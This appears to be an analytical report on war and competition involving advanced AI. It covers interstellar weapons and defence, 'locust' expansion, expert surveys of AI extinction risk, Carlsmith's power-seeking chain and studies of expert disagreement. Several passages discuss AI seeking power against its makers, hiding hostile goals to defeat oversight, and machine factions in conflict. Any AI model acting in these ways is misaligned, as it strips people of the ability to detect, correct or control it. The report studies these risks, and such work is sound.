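| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 1,050 AU | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 100,000 light years | 200,000 years | 42 AU | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 10 light years | 20 years | 630,000 km | 13 months | 37 days |
| 1 light hour | 2 hours | 7 km | 7 minutes | 36 seconds |

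Defenders who missed the launch would have much less time, because a projectile near the speed of light arrives soon after the light that reveals it. Suppose they first notice one at 0.9c when it appears to be a light hour away. By then it is only six light minutes away and will hit in under seven minutes. A laser fired immediately would reach it with about three and a half minutes left. To shift a one-kilogram projectile by 100 kilometres in that time, the defenders would have to push it sideways at about 475 metres per second. Even if they used just the pressure of light, this would still take only about three millionths of the energy that the projectile carries. But they would have to spot a small, cold object and hit it from the side while it swerves.

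Attackers could also try to overwhelm the defences. Millidge thinks one star's lasers could stop hundreds or thousands of projectiles a second. If each of 100 billion stars could stop 1,000, the whole galaxy could stop 10^14 a second. But he assumes the attackers' lasers have a power of 10^35 watts, which would be enough to launch nearly 10^18 one-kilogram projectiles a second, or nearly 10^15 one-tonne projectiles. The defenders might therefore need many more lasers than he assumes.

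Self-replicating probes could do more damage than either weapon if nobody noticed them. In Millidge's scenario, the attackers send them after bombardment has weakened the defenders' sensors, but they could send a few cold, drifting probes long before the war. If a probe and its descendants each made one copy every ten years, there would be about a trillion of them after 400 years. They could then build weapons inside the defenders' galaxy, where their information about targets would be years or centuries old instead of millions of years old. Millidge proposes monitoring every appreciable use of energy in the galaxy, which might work because industry gives off heat.

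Heat would also make the defenders easier to find. An anonymous online critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, points out that spreading a civilisation across space doesn't reduce its waste heat. It also objects that Millidge's assumption of evenly matched sides makes a stalemate more likely from the start. The critique contains physics errors of its own, but this second objection seems fair. A civilisation that held ten galaxies could survive losses that would ruin one with a single galaxy.

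Anders Sandberg, who helped write "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", had earlier concluded that war is unlikely on some scales but not on others. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, he says that a missile fired at Mars today would take months to arrive, which gives the target time to move. In Earth orbit, where everything is close together, lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. He thinks it would be hard for several hostile parties to share a solar system. The expansion of the universe separates the most distant regions too fast for even light to cross between them, so civilisations in those regions can't fight each other at all. Millidge also gives defenders only a small advantage within a single galaxy.

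However, Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in orbit towards defence. According to Nautilus, the astrobiologist Charles Cockell argues that a settlement on Mars would be too vulnerable to start a war, because a large enough hole in its dome could kill thousands. This vulnerability would restrain machines less, since they don't need air.

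### Winning without a battle

A civilisation could also lose most of the universe without anyone attacking it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this in a talk, *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), starting from the "strategy-stealing assumption" that agents with good values can compete by copying whatever works for their rivals. For example, an agent that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips could gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they use them.

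The assumption fails against what he calls "locusts", agents that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which other agents wouldn't do because they want to use the galaxy for something. Two paperclip makers in a wasteful race could both gain by agreeing to slow down, but locusts have no reason to agree because they want to burn resources.

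A small advantage in speed could matter a great deal. If careful settlers travel at 0.9c and locusts travel 1% faster, the locusts reach a galaxy a billion light years away about 11 million years earlier. Strong defence would discourage conquest, but it would also make the race more decisive, because whoever arrived first could keep the galaxy. Settlers who left a million years before the locusts would stay ahead for about 90 million light years.

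Carlsmith is sceptical of confident claims that war in space favours defence. If it doesn't, locusts could also force everyone else into an arms race. A commenter on his talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, and guessed that leaving locusts unchecked would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value. But this assumes that strong defence solves nearly the whole problem, and strong defence wouldn't help settlers who arrive second.

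It isn't clear that anyone would build locusts, or that burning a galaxy would make them faster. Carlsmith accepts that he chose their values to make the problem hard. But he sees a gradual pressure toward such values, because agents that come to value growth for its own sake may outcompete those that don't. He thinks the best futures would probably require limits on such competition, though he worries that whoever enforced the limits could become a tyrant.

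The winners of such a race might not be as empty as the name "locusts" suggests. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and Carlsmith leaves open whether such intelligence brings consciousness. Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, argues that human values came from harsh competition, which is a reason to doubt that competition always destroys what people care about. But humans evolved in small groups that had to raise children and share food, and interstellar probes would not have to do either.

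### Factions from the same civilisation

Machine factions that split from one civilisation would begin close together, where defence is weakest. The dark forest argument applies to them less than to strangers, because they would know where their rivals are and could inspect each other's code before separating. But that knowledge would go out of date, and a faction that last heard from its rival a thousand years ago might fear what that rival had become. Torres's argument implies that this fear would grow as the factions diverged, although machines could slow their divergence by copying themselves exactly.

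Humans who stayed on Earth would be vulnerable in a war between such factions, because a planet can't move out of the way of an attack. A faction in the outer solar system could threaten Earth with an asteroid, and people might depend on another faction in space to deflect it.

Millidge expects short wars early in a galaxy's history, if rival settlers reach it at about the same time, and then a lasting peace between galaxies. The prospect of that peace could be a reason to fight early. A faction that expects its rival to become unbeatable after leaving home faces a power shift, and may prefer to attack while it still can. The faction would have even more reason to attack if the rival were a locust, because no later agreement could hold the locust back.

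Factions that want resources for some other purpose could instead agree on which galaxies each would settle. If defence between galaxies is as strong as Millidge thinks, the agreement would only need to hold until the factions were far enough apart for each to protect its own share.

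## Expert surveys and probability estimates

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest series of surveys on what experts expect from AI, polling AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 10%, though the question did not mention war.

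### What the researchers were asked

The survey's main question is how likely "future AI advances" are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest round, the mean answer was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The previous round, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), had 2,778 respondents. Among the 1,321 who answered this question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

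The median doubled in a little over a year, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The median exaggerates the change because people tend to answer in round numbers, and the middle answer falls near the divide between 5% and 10%. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question in the latest round, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If 2% of respondents had answered 5% instead, the combined median would have dropped below 10%.

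The three versions of the question also produce inconsistent answers. One asks about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control future AI. This can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances of any kind, which the general question asks about. Yet its median was 10% in both 2022 and 2023, compared with 5% for the general question. Grace (2022), who leads the survey, suggested that this might be chance, because different people answered each version and the median was close to the divide between the two figures. Respondents may also find a specific story about losing control easier to imagine than "AI advances" in general. A third version asks only about the next 100 years, and in 2023 it had the same median as the general question, which has no time limit.

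Two questions about timing have a similar problem. In the latest round, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098, even though occupations are made up of tasks. If the wording can move a date by 56 years, it could easily double or halve a small probability.

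The researchers disagreed with each other, so their median answer of 10% isn't a consensus. As the commentator Richard Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the answers in the latest round were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%.

### Who answers, and who does not

AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. If people who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the results would be too high. For example, if those who didn't reply would have given 1% on average, the mean for everyone invited would be about 2.7% instead of 18%. If they would have given 30%, it would be about 29%. These cases are invented, and the real difference is probably smaller. Grace defends the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* against what she considers misconceptions. Portfolio reports that researchers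 at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told *Scientific American*, in "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", that many of them were written from the perspective of someone who already believes in the danger. Another study partly supports his criticism. When it put an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. But a researcher can think that extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about existing problems.

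Who is asked can affect the estimate more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions a forecasting tournament in which the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century was about 3%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave about 0.4%. The tournament asked about extinction alone, so its figures should be lower than those for extinction or disempowerment, but its experts and superforecasters gave different estimates even though they answered the same question.

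Language models give about the same answer as the researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The agreement doesn't confirm the researchers' estimate, because the models learned from text that includes the earlier surveys and many arguments about them.

### What these figures say about war

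None of these surveys includes a question about how likely a war between machines and humans is. The AI Impacts survey comes closest, with a question about how concerned respondents are about various scenarios over the next thirty years. In the latest round, 46% were substantially or extremely concerned about a powerful AI with wrongly set goals, compared with 83% for the spread of false information. Such an AI might fight its makers, but it could also do damage without fighting them.

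*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks, and they judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to become catastrophic by 2030. A loss of $100 billion, about the damage Hurricane Katrina caused, was enough to count as a catastrophe, so this result is less alarming than it sounds beside the other surveys. The 24 risks appear to match a catalogue kept at MIT, which includes AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones and harm from several AI systems interacting. If so, neither of these two was among the five risks the experts considered most severe.

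In a small 2021 survey, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say which of several scenarios had led to it. One scenario was a war that AI had made worse. They listed it separately from a takeover by a superintelligence, so it probably covers mainly wars between humans. None of the surveys mentioned here covers a war between machine factions or between civilisations.

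An estimate of extinction risk can't substitute for the missing estimate of war. It includes plagues that people design with AI's help, massacres too quick to be wars, and the slow displacement described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and it leaves out every war that humans win. The chance of war equals the chance of extinction or disempowerment, multiplied by the share of it that would come through war, then divided by the chance that humans would lose such a war. The table applies this formula to the survey's median of 10%, using invented values for the other two numbers and assuming at most one war.

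| Share of the 10% that comes through war | Chance that humans lose a war | Implied chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 25% | 32% |

Two researchers who both answered 10% could therefore hold probabilities of war that differ by a factor of nearly thirty. The median better supports the more modest claim that many people in the field take seriously the chance of permanently losing control.

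### Estimates built as chains

Some philosophers have tried to make such estimates easier to check by breaking them into steps. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lists six steps that would all have to happen by 2070. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of the whole sequence. The last two columns show the result if every figure except the last is ten percentage points lower or higher.

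| Step | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
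| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

Each change is only ten points, well within the error of a guess about 2070, but together they change the result by a factor of more than six. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%, and raising just the two 40% steps to 56% would be enough to reach that. Treating the first step as certain and leaving the rest unchanged gives 7.9%.

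The third step depends partly on the argument for instrumental convergence. Thorstad, one of the report's reviewers, doubts that argument and put the final probability at less than one in a million. Another reviewer, Soares, put it above 77%. Using the same six steps didn't bring their estimates closer, but it does let readers see where they differ.

The chain is more informative for forecasting conflict if it stops after the fourth step. The first four steps have a combined probability of 13.5%, and they end with machines seeking power against their makers' wishes and doing great damage. Humans keep or regain control in about 8 of those 13.5 percentage points. Those cases would include a war that the machines lost, but the headline figure of 5% excludes them. The 13.5% is still not an estimate of the probability of war, because an AI could do a trillion dollars of damage through fraud or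 sabotage. The chain also doesn't cover machines fighting each other.

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), in which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compared AI systems with nation-states, considers four ways humanity could survive. A scientific barrier might stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, or people might prevent this by banning the research. If AI does become that powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity. If they don't, people might still reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed.

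Someone who thinks each of the four has an even chance of failing gets a 6.25% chance that all four fail. If each has a 40% chance of failing, the result is 2.6%; at 60% it is 13%, and at 90% it is 66%. (These examples are this report's own.) Someone who gives all four the same chance of failing would have to put it below about 32% to keep the overall risk under 1%. Anyone who calls the danger negligible should be able to say which of the four they trust and why.

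It's easy to get the conditional probabilities wrong in this kind of calculation. AI systems with hostile goals may also hide them, which would make oversight less likely to work. If this raises oversight's chance of failing from 50% to 80%, the overall probability rises from 6.25% to 10%. People who judge each safeguard by itself will tend to miss this and arrive at too low a number.

The number of steps also affects the estimate. A person who answers 80% to every step gets 41% from a chain of four steps, 26% from six and 17% from eight. Splitting a step in two shouldn't change the result, but the result will fall if people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. A list of steps to disaster may also leave out other routes to it, which makes the total too low, or ways to survive, which makes the total too high.

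### Where optimists and pessimists part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for where people's reasoning diverges. They used language models to extract conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and early 2026. They compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions could not both be right.

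Many of the disagreements in a pair follow from others. The researchers call a disagreement a root if settling the others wouldn't remove it. The table compares what the guests' arguments consisted of with what the root disagreements were about.

| Kind of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
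| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists mostly accept the same facts about current AI and want the same things. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence for ever, but both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a failure could be corrected afterwards, and whether people will develop countermeasures in time, as they usually have for new technologies, when there may be no second chance.

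Across the whole debate, the most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for humans (14 arguments from 12 guests). Ten guests saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. In six arguments, guests claimed that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because people design it and it did not evolve. Koçak and colleagues describe the split as one between design and emergence, or whether AI is a product whose behaviour its makers can foresee or something that keeps developing in ways they don't foresee. The dispute about breeding and natural selection is about much the same question.

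The guests on one podcast aren't a random sample of experts, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be the reasons they hold their views. The analysis also relies heavily on language models, although two people who checked 200 of the extracted arguments found none that were invented. An earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months likewise found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and their views moved only a little closer together.

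LeCun's reassurance depends partly on machines opposing other machines. He expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting lead, and each person's AI assistant to block other AI systems' attempts to manipulate that person. This assumes that many AI systems would keep acting in their users' interests and be strong enough to stop the rest. Yampolskiy answers that they might have to succeed every time. None of the surveys asked researchers whether they agree with LeCun or Yampolskiy.
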